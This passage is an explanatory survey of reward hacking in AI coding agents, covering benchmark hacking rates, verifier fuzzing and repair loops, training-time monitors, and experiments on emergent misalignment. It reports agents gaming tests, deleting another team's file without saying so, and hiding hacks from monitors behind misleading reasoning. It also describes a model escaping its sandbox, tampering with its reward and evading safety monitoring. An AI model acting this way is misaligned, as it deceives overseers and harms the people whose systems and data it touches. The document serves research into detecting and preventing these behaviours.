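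|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For most models, a general warning roughly halved the rate of reward hacking. Designers can't always do better, because they can't forbid a shortcut they don't know about. Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, hacked more often after the warning. In one episode, it reasoned that using the reference solution was legitimate problem-solving rather than an exploit, and used it.

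These rates are a lower bound on hacking, since the software monitors only the planted files. In another respect they may be too high, because a flag proves that the agent accessed a file but not that it used what it found. The folder's explanatory note, as Roth and colleagues print it, describes the files' purpose without forbidding anyone to read them. The rates for runs without an added instruction therefore include some behavior that a lenient reader might excuse. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the full reference solution and offered to redo the task without it. GLM-5.2, after being told not to read the folder's contents, ran the scripts inside and made the more doubtful argument that the ban covered only reading them.

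Models hacked more often on tasks that took longer to solve. But in half of the hacked runs under the general warning, the first hack came in the first quarter of the episode. Many agents apparently took the shortcut when they first explored the files, before spending long on an honest attempt.

The method comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of text games in which the researchers planted hidden answers and exploitable bugs. In series of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again. The researchers call hacking "addictive", but a simpler possible explanation is that the agent remembered from earlier games where to find the hidden answer.

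### Gray Swan's tracker

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, covers more recent models. For each of 20 models, its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

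GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, at 0.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), while Grok 4.7 reached 50.9%. Google's models varied most, with rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences within one company suggest that hacking depends on the details of how developers train each model.

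According to Faisal, Gray Swan's broad definition covers interference with the scorer, self-defeating ways of achieving a goal, and actions that overstep the agent's limits. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The scorer could have been right that the agent freed up the space, but the deletion harmed people whose interests the stated goal did not mention.

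### Why the rates cannot be compared

The same act can count as a hack on one benchmark and not on another. Opening a planted solution counts as hacking under Roth and colleagues' measure, even if the agent writes its own fix. Writing a special case for a visible test counts as hacking under Thaman's rules, but it would not trigger Roth and colleagues' alarm on the planted folder. Neither benchmark tests for damage to another team's files.

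The studies also gave agents different opportunities to earn the reward without doing the task. Roth and colleagues made a complete solution accessible on every task, whereas Thaman's agents had to find weaknesses of a kind that common evaluation setups already contain. Changing only the instructions lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5% to 0% in the terminal tasks. A rate therefore describes a model in a particular environment with a particular prompt.

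Roth and colleagues ran four of the models from their study on two other benchmarks and found that hacking rates varied greatly between them. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The models hacked 78 to 100% of these tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark of cheating by coding agents, the same models hacked at most 2% of the time. The models' ranking also changed, with GLM-5.2 hacking the most of the four in the terminal tasks and the least on ImpossibleBench.

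How often a model exploits its environment can vary widely from one hack to another, even within a single benchmark. In the text games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a hidden solution in 1.8% of trajectories but exploited a planted bug in 36%. A developer who tested only for the first hack would have concluded that the model rarely hacks.

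## Hardening verifiers and correcting rewards during training

Developers can remove opportunities for reward hacking before training begins, or detect hacks during training and respond by changing the reward, the data or the environment. Early measures require fewer resources, but they cover only the weaknesses that people or programs have already found.

### Removing shortcuts in advance

For the date bug, a developer would delete later changes from the repository's history and keep the grading tests out of the agent's reach. The developer would also cut network access, since the repair needs nothing from outside. Similar precautions sharply reduced hacking in Thaman's benchmark, but they don't help against the wrong patch in episode 4, which passes because the tests check too little.

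Large developers also have to vet environments as fast as they build them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company fell behind in spring 2026. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration, and reinstated those only after they were repaired. Some flawed environments still stayed in training too long because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

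### Fuzzing the verifier

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs to find those it handles wrongly. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers:

1. Write a few tasks with known answers.
2. Generate submissions with known faults, such as code that prints the expected output without computing it.
3. Score each submission with the verifier and with a stricter reference version.
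4. Look at the submissions that only the first one accepts, add checks that reject them, and try again with new variations.

For the date bug, the generated patches might include one that hard-codes a date from the tests and one that swaps day and month only when the month is impossible. The second would pass the tests, and the developer would learn that they need a date such as 04.03.2026.

Ray planted common bugs in three small verifiers. The buggy versions accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Ray also added the checks one at a time to measure their effects. For programs, refusing to count printed text as a result lowered the false-pass rate from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests lowered it to zero. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer removed most of the false passes, but a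 check for contradictory answers removed none.

A stricter verifier may also reject good work. Ray ran two existing mathematics checkers on 100 answers, 60 of them wrong. One accepted 10 of the wrong answers. The other accepted none, but it could parse only 76% of the 100 answers, compared with 90% for the first. A validator for tool calls rejected all 80 bad calls only because it could not parse any of them. The main fuzzing tests for tool calls and programs contained no correct submissions, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. A useful fuzzing set therefore needs varied correct solutions as well as wrong ones.

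### A loop of attack and repair

A fuzzer generates only the kinds of mistake that its author thought of. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) have agents look for exploits instead. In a preliminary audit, they asked three models to cheat on 1,860 terminal tasks without showing them the verifier's code. The models found exploits in 409 tasks (22%), many of which had several. One task required a working virtual display, and its verifier accepted fake packages, a fake process or a fake program that printed the right screen sizes.

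Their method alternates between attack and repair:

1. The software runs the reference solution and notes which files it changes. From then on, only files in those places pass from the agent's sandbox to a separate grading sandbox.
2. An attacking agent, which can read the verifier's code, tries to earn the reward without doing the task. A judge model sets aside attempts that did the task after all.
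3. A repairing agent studies the exploit and changes the verifier, the agent's sandbox or the list of files that pass between them.
4. If the repair passes three checks, the attacker starts again on the new version, for up to 15 rounds.

Repairs to a verifier need these checks because a verifier can block cheats by rejecting more solutions of every kind, including honest ones. In the first check, a reviewer rejects repairs that weaken the tests or change what counts as finishing the task. The second replays known honest solutions, all of which must pass. In the third, an agent that sees only the original instruction must still be able to solve the task. In one case, a repair passed all 11 replays, but the third check showed that it would have rejected a new honest solution that needed an extra file.

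The table shows success rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. The agents in the loop used a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Environment | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits as hints | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
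| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Full loop without the checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Without the checks, the verifier was slightly harder to attack but rejected far more honest work. Repeating the attack after each repair also helped. When the researchers instead collected up to 15 successful attacks and then made one validated repair, attackers with the verifier's code still succeeded 83.3% of the time.

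In a repair task for the Astropy library, the attacker disabled a comparison function that the tests borrowed from another library. The repairing agent wrote its own comparison function, but the attacker overwrote that too, so the repairing agent built the comparison directly into the tests. The version repaired only once still relied on the borrowed function, and all three later attacks on it succeeded, while all three attacks on the repeatedly repaired version failed.

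Even after the full loop, an attacker that could read the verifier's code usually succeeded. A policy in training normally can't read that code, but it gets feedback from thousands of scored attempts, so these attack rates don't directly measure how likely it is to succeed. Zeng and colleagues leave training with hardened verifiers to future work.

### The Qwen team's behavior monitor

In the Qwen team's survey of its training data, agents still profited from retrieving published solutions after the team had cleaned up the environments. *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that looks for such behavior during training:

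1. The system logs each episode's commands, network connections, version-control operations, opened and edited files, and final patch.
2. The monitor compares this log with a set of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, what the agent might have learned from the shortcut, and how to respond. Examples are searching for the original pull request and opening a GitHub page that shows the accepted fix.
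3. If the log matches a high-risk pattern, the trainer applies a penalty at the level of tokens, which reduces the reward for the shortcut.
4. After each interval of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent episodes, mostly ones that passed or triggered the monitor. New shortcuts that recur go into the pattern set for the next round.

The team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The table gives the averages, and its last row is the sum of the two above it.

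| Share of episodes | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and triggered the monitor ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The ordinary benchmark score fell by almost 8 points, while the clean score rose by 20. A developer who looked only at the ordinary score would have chosen the model that hacked more. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training even as clean passes fell sharply.

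However, a pass counts as clean if the monitor doesn't flag it, and training had penalized one of the two models for being flagged. If that model learned to fetch fixes in a way that none of the monitor's patterns cover, those passes would count as clean. The monitor may also flag harmless behavior, such as reading old changes to understand the code. A model that learned to avoid such behavior would get a higher clean score without getting better at repairs.

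### What an independent measure would need

To measure hacking independently, the team needs a detector that it doesn't use in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep. People should also label a sample of episodes, including some that the detector did not flag, to estimate how many hacks it misses. Alternatively, the team could test both models on bugs with no published fix, in sealed sandboxes and with strong hidden tests. The ordinary pass rate would then be enough, because these conditions would remove the main shortcuts.

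In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) proposes comparing the training monitor with an independent one to tell whether agents cheat less or just hide it better. Suppose agents cheat openly in 40% of episodes and each monitor catches 90% of open cheating, so both flag 36% of episodes. After training with a penalty, the training monitor flags only 4%. If cheating has declined, the independent monitor should also flag about 4%. But suppose agents still cheat in 40% of episodes and now hide it, so that the training monitor catches 10% of the cheating and the independent one catches 60%. The independent monitor would then flag 24% of episodes.

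The comparison works only if the second monitor is better at catching hidden cheating, which is not guaranteed. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that tricks learned against one judge model also fooled judges that were not used in training.

### When a penalty favors concealment

In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, a reasoning model that lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating eventually kept cheating without revealing its intent. Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to work out when this should happen. A successful cheat earns 1. Cheating costs the agent k, and hiding it costs a further c. The monitor catches open cheating with probability d_O and hidden cheating with probability d_K, and a cheat that it catches earns nothing. The expected payoffs are

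- open cheating: 1 − d_O − k
- hidden cheating: 1 − d_K − c − k

Hidden cheating therefore earns more than open cheating if d_O − d_K > c. With d_O = 0.9, d_K = 0.3 and both costs at 0.05, open cheating earns 0.05 and hidden cheating earns 0.60.

Whether the agent cheats at all depends on the reward for honest work. Suppose effort reduces that reward from 1 to 0.7. On a task the agent is sure it can solve, the penalty then works as intended. If the task has a probability w of being impossible, honest work earns 0.7 × (1 − w) on average, which is less than the 0.60 from cheating once w exceeds about 14%. On a task that is certainly impossible, the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating to make giving up the better choice.

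Removing the reward for all cheating, including cheating the monitor misses, makes cheating worse for the agent than giving up. Another remedy is to reward agents for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In this example, this reward would have to exceed 0.60, and the developer would need to check some of the reports. Hochberg says OpenAI is adding rewards for identifying broken tasks and leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an episode.

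Experiments on penalties have had mixed results. Wong and colleagues trained a small model in three environments that it could exploit. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but were more likely to teach evasion, and a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. By contrast, *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a flat penalty reduced hacking while performance on the real task kept improving. That penalty required some access to the true reward or some knowledge of whether the model had hacked, which developers usually lack.

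### Repairing the environment while training continues

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) at Tencent leave the reward of a flagged attempt unchanged and fix the environment it exploited (*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*). Suppose two attempts use the same exploit, but one includes an innocent-sounding explanation that fools the monitor. If flagged attempts were penalized, only the other attempt would lose its reward, so training would favor the innocent-sounding explanation. Leaving both rewards unchanged removes that advantage. For the same reason, they look for hacks only in what the code does, not in the model's reasoning.

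When an attempt passes, detectors check whether it changed the tests, read files containing answers, or tampered with the tests' comparisons. They also rerun the code in a clean sandbox. An optional detector for weak tests generates five new inputs and runs the passing attempts on them. If their outputs differ, at least one attempt must be wrong.

A repairing agent then proposes a change, such as making the tests read-only, moving exposed answers out of reach or adding a test. The change must pass three gates:

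1. The task description, the function definitions and the existing scored tests remain intact.
2. Every exploit that triggered the repair now fails.
3. The reference solution still passes, as do earlier passing attempts that no detector flagged.

Later attempts use the repaired version, and the software tries the same fix on similar repositories. In the main experiment, 11 direct repairs and 341 copied ones covered all 256 training repositories.

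For the date bug, a repair could add 04.03.2026 to the tests. The patch in episode 4 would fail the new test, and the reference fix would pass it. The wrong patch would still get its advantage of +0.5 in the current update, but −0.375 if a later group repeated the same outcomes.

The gates also protect against repairs triggered by false alarms. If the flagged attempt was correct, a repair would have to reject it while accepting other correct solutions, which is impossible if the tests treat all correct solutions alike. In the two main repair runs, the gates stopped all 448 such repairs. But tests don't always treat correct solutions alike. The repair that Zeng and colleagues caught with a fresh attempt had passed every replay, yet it would have rejected honest work.

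### Penalize, drop or repair

Lu and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to compare several responses to detected hacks. The last column shows the share of 120 new tasks that the trained model honestly solved at least once in eight attempts. Before this training, the model solved 24.2%.

| Response | Hacked attempts during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
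| Penalty, with a monitor that reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty, with a monitor that reads only code | 0.25% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, with detectors that check what the code does | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Drop the task | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Drop the attempt | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the environment | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Of the three penalties, only the one using a monitor that read the model's reasoning led agents to conceal their hacks. They learned to describe reading the test answers as "preheating" a cache, and after step 67 the monitor caught less than 1% of hacks. The other two penalties nearly eliminated hacking, probably because they depended on what the code did rather than how the agents explained it.

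Those two penalties did punish valid solutions. The detectors that checked the code's behavior removed the reward from more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks, mainly because correct but slow programs timed out in the clean sandbox. The monitor that read only code flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. By then hacks were so rare that it penalized about 86 valid solutions for every hack it caught.

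Dropping tasks was the worst response. It removed 251 of the 256 repositories by step 55, partly because a single false alarm was enough to remove a task. With 16 valid solutions in a group and a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. Dropping tasks also removes hard tasks early because, without any defense, hacking emerged 2.4 times as fast on them as on easy ones.

Dropping only the flagged attempts kept every task, but 18.2% of groups produced no update. Lu and colleagues attribute this to hard tasks on which exploits crowded out honest solutions. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a hacking rate of 0.23%, so false alarms or groups in which every attempt failed may account for many of the missing updates.

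Repair gave the best result, but its lead over dropping attempts is less certain than it looks in the table. With one attempt per task, the model trained with repair solved 19.7% of tasks, and the one trained by dropping attempts solved 18.0%. The 20 training runs covered about as many settings, so each figure seems to come from a single run. The researchers had also trained the model beforehand to imitate 3,000 examples of hacking, and its tasks were single-turn edits, which are much simpler than a 60-turn repair task.

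### Repairs that come late

Repair starts only after an exploit is detected, and the policy keeps earning rewards for the exploit until the fix takes effect. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, delaying repair by 20 or 50 steps did little to increase hacking, which took off only around step 72 when there was no defense. Repairing the training environments of a model that had already learned to hack cut hacking there from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still hacked in 85.7% of attempts on new, unrepaired tasks.

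Developers can instead return to an earlier version of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic changed the environments before it resumed training. Returning to an earlier version wastes the computing time spent on the discarded training, but the restored model has not yet learned the behavior.

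None of this helps with exploits that nobody detects. Hochberg points out that developers fix the flaws their monitors reveal, so these fixes can also favor cheating that the monitors miss.

### Does every fixed reward stop working?

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as the policy becomes more capable, so the verifier has to change too. The argument assumes that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want. This is convincing for most software, since nobody can write down everything a user expects from a web page, but much weaker for tasks with an exact specification. For example, if the task is to find two factors of a large number, multiplying them checks exactly what is required.

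The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as intended. But a verifier can reject any program it cannot confirm is correct, and the theorem does not imply that a reward gets worse during training.

The next premise is that training widens the gap between the proxy and the intended goal. The team's run without a monitor supports this, because clean passes fell late in training while the pass rate could stay high. But false passes did not become more common in Zhang's experiment with leaky tests, so the premise may hold only for exploits that work across many tasks.

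The team also assumes that a more capable policy will find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. In an assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, but it gives no figures. A greater ability to cheat does not always mean more cheating, however. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models, cheated least. Zeng and colleagues showed that a weaker model can make verifiers considerably harder for stronger models to exploit.

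Environments that stay unchanged during training can also resist hacking for a while. In one of the runs by Lu and colleagues, the repairing agent made what repairs it could before training and copied them to similar repositories, which secured 192 of the 256. With no further repairs, hacking averaged 0.05% over 160 steps, though this was a short run with a small model.

The team's other reason is that a fixed reward stops giving useful information once the policy passes almost everything. But harder tasks can solve that problem without a different kind of verifier.

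The evidence supports checking verifiers throughout training and repairing those that fail, though it does not show that all verifiers must fail. Frequent changes to verifiers make progress harder to measure. When the Qwen team adds a pattern to its monitor, it changes what counts as a "clean" pass, so clean scores from different stages of training are comparable only if the team computes them all with the same detector.

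## Whether rewarded hacks change behaviour on other tasks

The model that Lu and colleagues trained to hack kept hacking on new coding tasks, but those tasks closely resembled its training tasks. The effect of such training in other situations is less clear, for instance when an agent handles a customer's data or decides whether to admit a failure.

A policy rewarded for hacks may learn only those hacks. It may learn *reward-seeking*, the habit of doing whatever the grader seems likely to reward. Or it may become prone to wider misconduct, such as lying or sabotage, even where this earns no reward.

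### Telling the outcomes apart

Suppose training on repairs like the date bug has rewarded agents for switching off the tests. Each outcome predicts different behavior in new situations.

| New situation | Only the hacks | Reward-seeking | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another repository with tests the agent can switch off | Switches them off | Switches them off | Probably switches them off |
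| An office task with an unfamiliar flaw in its scoring | Works normally | Uses the flaw if it finds it | May use the flaw |
| A task where the agent believes the grader rewards admitting failure | Behaves as before | Admits failure | May lie anyway |
| A question where harmful advice earns no reward | Answers normally | Answers normally | May give harmful advice |

A fair test also needs a control model trained for the same length of time on the same tasks with the flaws fixed, because long training can itself change behavior. Good behavior is weak evidence if the model recognizes the test, since a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it believes that doing so scores well.

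### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Concern about wider misconduct began with training by imitation. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier team trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

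In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same effect from reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They describe the original procedure:

1. The researchers tell a model about certain hacks. In one version, they train it on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that describe the hacks. In the other, they describe the hacks in the prompt.
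2. They train the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own production training, where the hacks work.
3. They test the model on unrelated tasks.

One hack ends the program with a success code before any test has checked its output. Another returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so in the date bug it would match 4 March or any other date. A third adds a settings file that changes the test report to "passed".

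Six evaluations measured wider misconduct. In three, the model answered questions about its goals, about its views on matters such as its own autonomy, or on open-ended topics such as how to make money quickly. The other three gave the model a chance to disrupt a monitor, to frame a colleague, or to accept an offer, written in a simple cipher, to copy itself out of its developer's control.

Models that learned to hack became misaligned on these evaluations. The synthetic documents alone had not raised the rate of misalignment, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused it. The coding environments were real, but the researchers had given the models knowledge of the hacks. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a model hacks, but does not measure how often ordinary training would lead a model to do so.

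### Safety training and permission to hack

The most direct remedy is to prevent the hacking. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried ordinary safety training with human feedback after the model had learned to hack. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed it.

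Another remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of such instructions. One is to hack at every opportunity, because this helps the developers find flaws in their environments. Another is that the model's only goal is to pass the grading script. For comparison, other versions forbid hacking or describe it as a sign of a dangerous AI.

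If the prompt forbids hacking, rewarding a hack also rewards disobedience, which can occur on other tasks too. This doesn't happen when the prompt permits hacking, because the model has followed instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that permission breaks a link between hacking and bad character that the model learned from ordinary text.

Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in the researchers' experiment, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. The model generated its attempts with the permission in its prompt, trained on them with the same prompt, and was tested without it. When the researchers instead added the permission to finished episodes and trained a model to imitate them, misconduct remained, especially in agent tasks.

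Giving a model permission to hack does not stop the hacking itself. In the reproduction by Golechha and colleagues, a small model learned to hack under all six versions of the prompt, and learned fastest when the prompt encouraged hacking. Inoculation did not clearly reduce misconduct, and models trained with permission had the highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing a colleague.

Inoculation can also leave misconduct that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for false answers. When they tested the model on other subjects with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own outputs and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from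 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's training used both the model's own outputs and its reasoning, which may help explain the better result. But Dubiński and colleagues trained only by imitation, so it is uncertain how much of this hidden misconduct reinforcement learning with inoculation would leave.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether a general belief that hacking is harmless could replace the prompt. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior. They then trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass by exiting early or hard-coding the expected outputs. Training on the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment.

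### The open-model reproduction

Golechha and colleagues built their environments from programming-contest problems and added the three hacks. They removed problems that a strong model could easily solve, which left little reward for honest solutions. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish the full training process, and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

All four models learned to hack under most settings when the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. When the models knew about the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

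Misconduct was much less consistent. The researchers dropped two of Anthropic's six evaluations because open models often denied having goals and could not read the cipher. They also replaced the automatic judges, which had counted gibberish and confusion as misconduct. The table shows misconduct rates on the remaining evaluations for some of the models that learned to hack.

| Model | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
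|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |

The averages don't show these differences. The first model's published average is 12.8%, which matches the sum of its four rates divided by six, as if it had scored zero on the two dropped evaluations. Dividing by four gives 19.3%, most of which comes from one evaluation.

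Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more than a control version trained with the hacks disabled. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because its control had also become more prone to misconduct.

### A penalty that made reasoning misleading

Golechha and colleagues also varied the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a higher penalty, Olmo 32B more often wrote reasoning about an honest solution and then submitted a hack.

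The reward depended on passing the tests, not on whether the reasoning matched the code, but the penalty applied to every token, including the reasoning. Suppose two attempts use the same hack and earn 4 points each. One explains the hack in words that the starting model would rarely write and loses 0.8 points to the penalty. The other describes an ordinary solution and loses only 0.2, so training favors the misleading explanation.

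The effect recurred across three random seeds. Applying the penalty only to the submitted code roughly halved the mismatch, and a separate penalty for mismatched reasoning largely removed it. But models whose reasoning openly described the hack misbehaved more on the other evaluations. Golechha and colleagues suspect that a model that hacks without reasoning about it has memorized a trick, so less of the behaviour carries over. If so, a setting that makes hacks harder to monitor may also limit their effect on other tasks.

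### Hacks that models found for themselves

In 2026, Redwood Research trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable coding environments, without giving them documents or hints. Both models found hacks through reinforcement learning alone. In an environment designed to block simple tricks, GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

Both models hacked more on some unfamiliar tasks, but they often tried one exploit and then stopped. They showed almost no misconduct on Anthropic's six evaluations. Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, but it had also done so before training. Adding a severe warning against hacking partway through training reduced hacking only temporarily, and wider misconduct did not rise.

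These results leave open whether the models had become reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. They train two copies of a model on synthetic documents. One copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, wants ordinary loops. The other copy reads the reverse. The *grader gap* is

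share of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If one copy uses list comprehensions 90% of the time and the other 20%, the gap is 70 points. The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both authorities and negative for one that follows the other authority.

Hacking training raised the average gap for GPT-OSS from 33 to 86 points, and for Kimi by much less. GPT-OSS had therefore learned more than a set of fixed tricks, although it showed almost no wider misconduct. It followed the grader's preference when it had that information, but on unfamiliar tasks it often failed to find out how to earn the reward.

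### Evidence from company training

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. In one honesty test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the later version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or task completion.

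OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines o3 at the same stage. In alignment tests, the share of episodes where the model said it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also reasoned more about rewards and sometimes searched the environment for a grader. Yet successful hacks remained very rare in training, and the researchers found no malicious persona. Reward-seeking can therefore grow even when rewarded hacks are rare, perhaps because working out what a grader rewards also helps the model complete tasks honestly.

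In August 2026, Anthropic tested the effect of many rewarded hacks more directly. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had hacked in past training or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat.

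The model before this training, and several released models, did not misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI also suspects that training reinforced probing of infrastructure and that this behaviour carried over to its evaluations. Anthropic describes its model as strongly motivated to score well and willing to do harm to do so. This fits reward-seeking better than a general wish to do harm, but severe reward-seeking can be just as dangerous to the owners of the systems it attacks.

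Anthropic used real environments but chose only flawed ones, so the mix was unrealistic. Another model generated the results of every tool call in the tests, so no real system was at risk. The experiment shows that concentrated exposure to flawed environments can cause misconduct, but it doesn't establish how much a few of them cause in an ordinary training run.

Real incidents have been harder to trace to training. Anthropic later assessed four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. The most worrying behavior was a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and Anthropic found no single root cause for it. This biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning episodes but did not become more common during training. Adding more environments designed to teach good conduct reduced it.

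### Why the findings differ

The table shows which parts of the main experiments were realistic and which were constructed. *Shallow Beliefs* and the work by Dubiński and colleagues used constructed settings throughout.

| Experiment | Realistic part | Constructed part | Behavior beyond the trained hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Production coding environments | Documents or prompts that describe the hacks | Broad misconduct |
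| Golechha and colleagues | Open models with standard training methods | Contest problems with three added hacks, documents and prompts | Uneven misconduct |
| Redwood Research's models | Models found the hacks themselves | Environments selected or built to be hackable | Reward-seeking, almost no wider misconduct |
| Anthropic's 80 environments | Environments from real training | A mix of only flawed environments, simulated tests | Severe misconduct in pursuit of scores |
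| OpenAI's o3 | A real training run | Alignment tests | More reasoning about grading |

Prior exposure to descriptions of hacking could explain part of the pattern. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that only discuss hacking can raise or lower its rate. In the open-model reproduction, synthetic documents alone increased misconduct in two of the four models, before any hack had earned a reward. Such documents may teach a model to associate hacking with a bad character. But Anthropic's 2025 experiment also produced misconduct when the hacks appeared only in the prompt, so misconduct can arise without the documents. Repeating Redwood's training on the same model and environments, with and without prior training on such documents, would test this explanation directly.

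The choice of model clearly affects how far hacking spreads. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI reports that GPT-OSS models carried hacking over to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. This does not settle why models differ in wider misconduct. Neither GPT-OSS 120B nor Kimi K2.5 is immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when researchers trained them to imitate insecure code. Golechha and colleagues suggest that Claude may have a firmer sense of its own character than open models do, or may associate hacking more strongly with wrongdoing, but they have not tested either idea.

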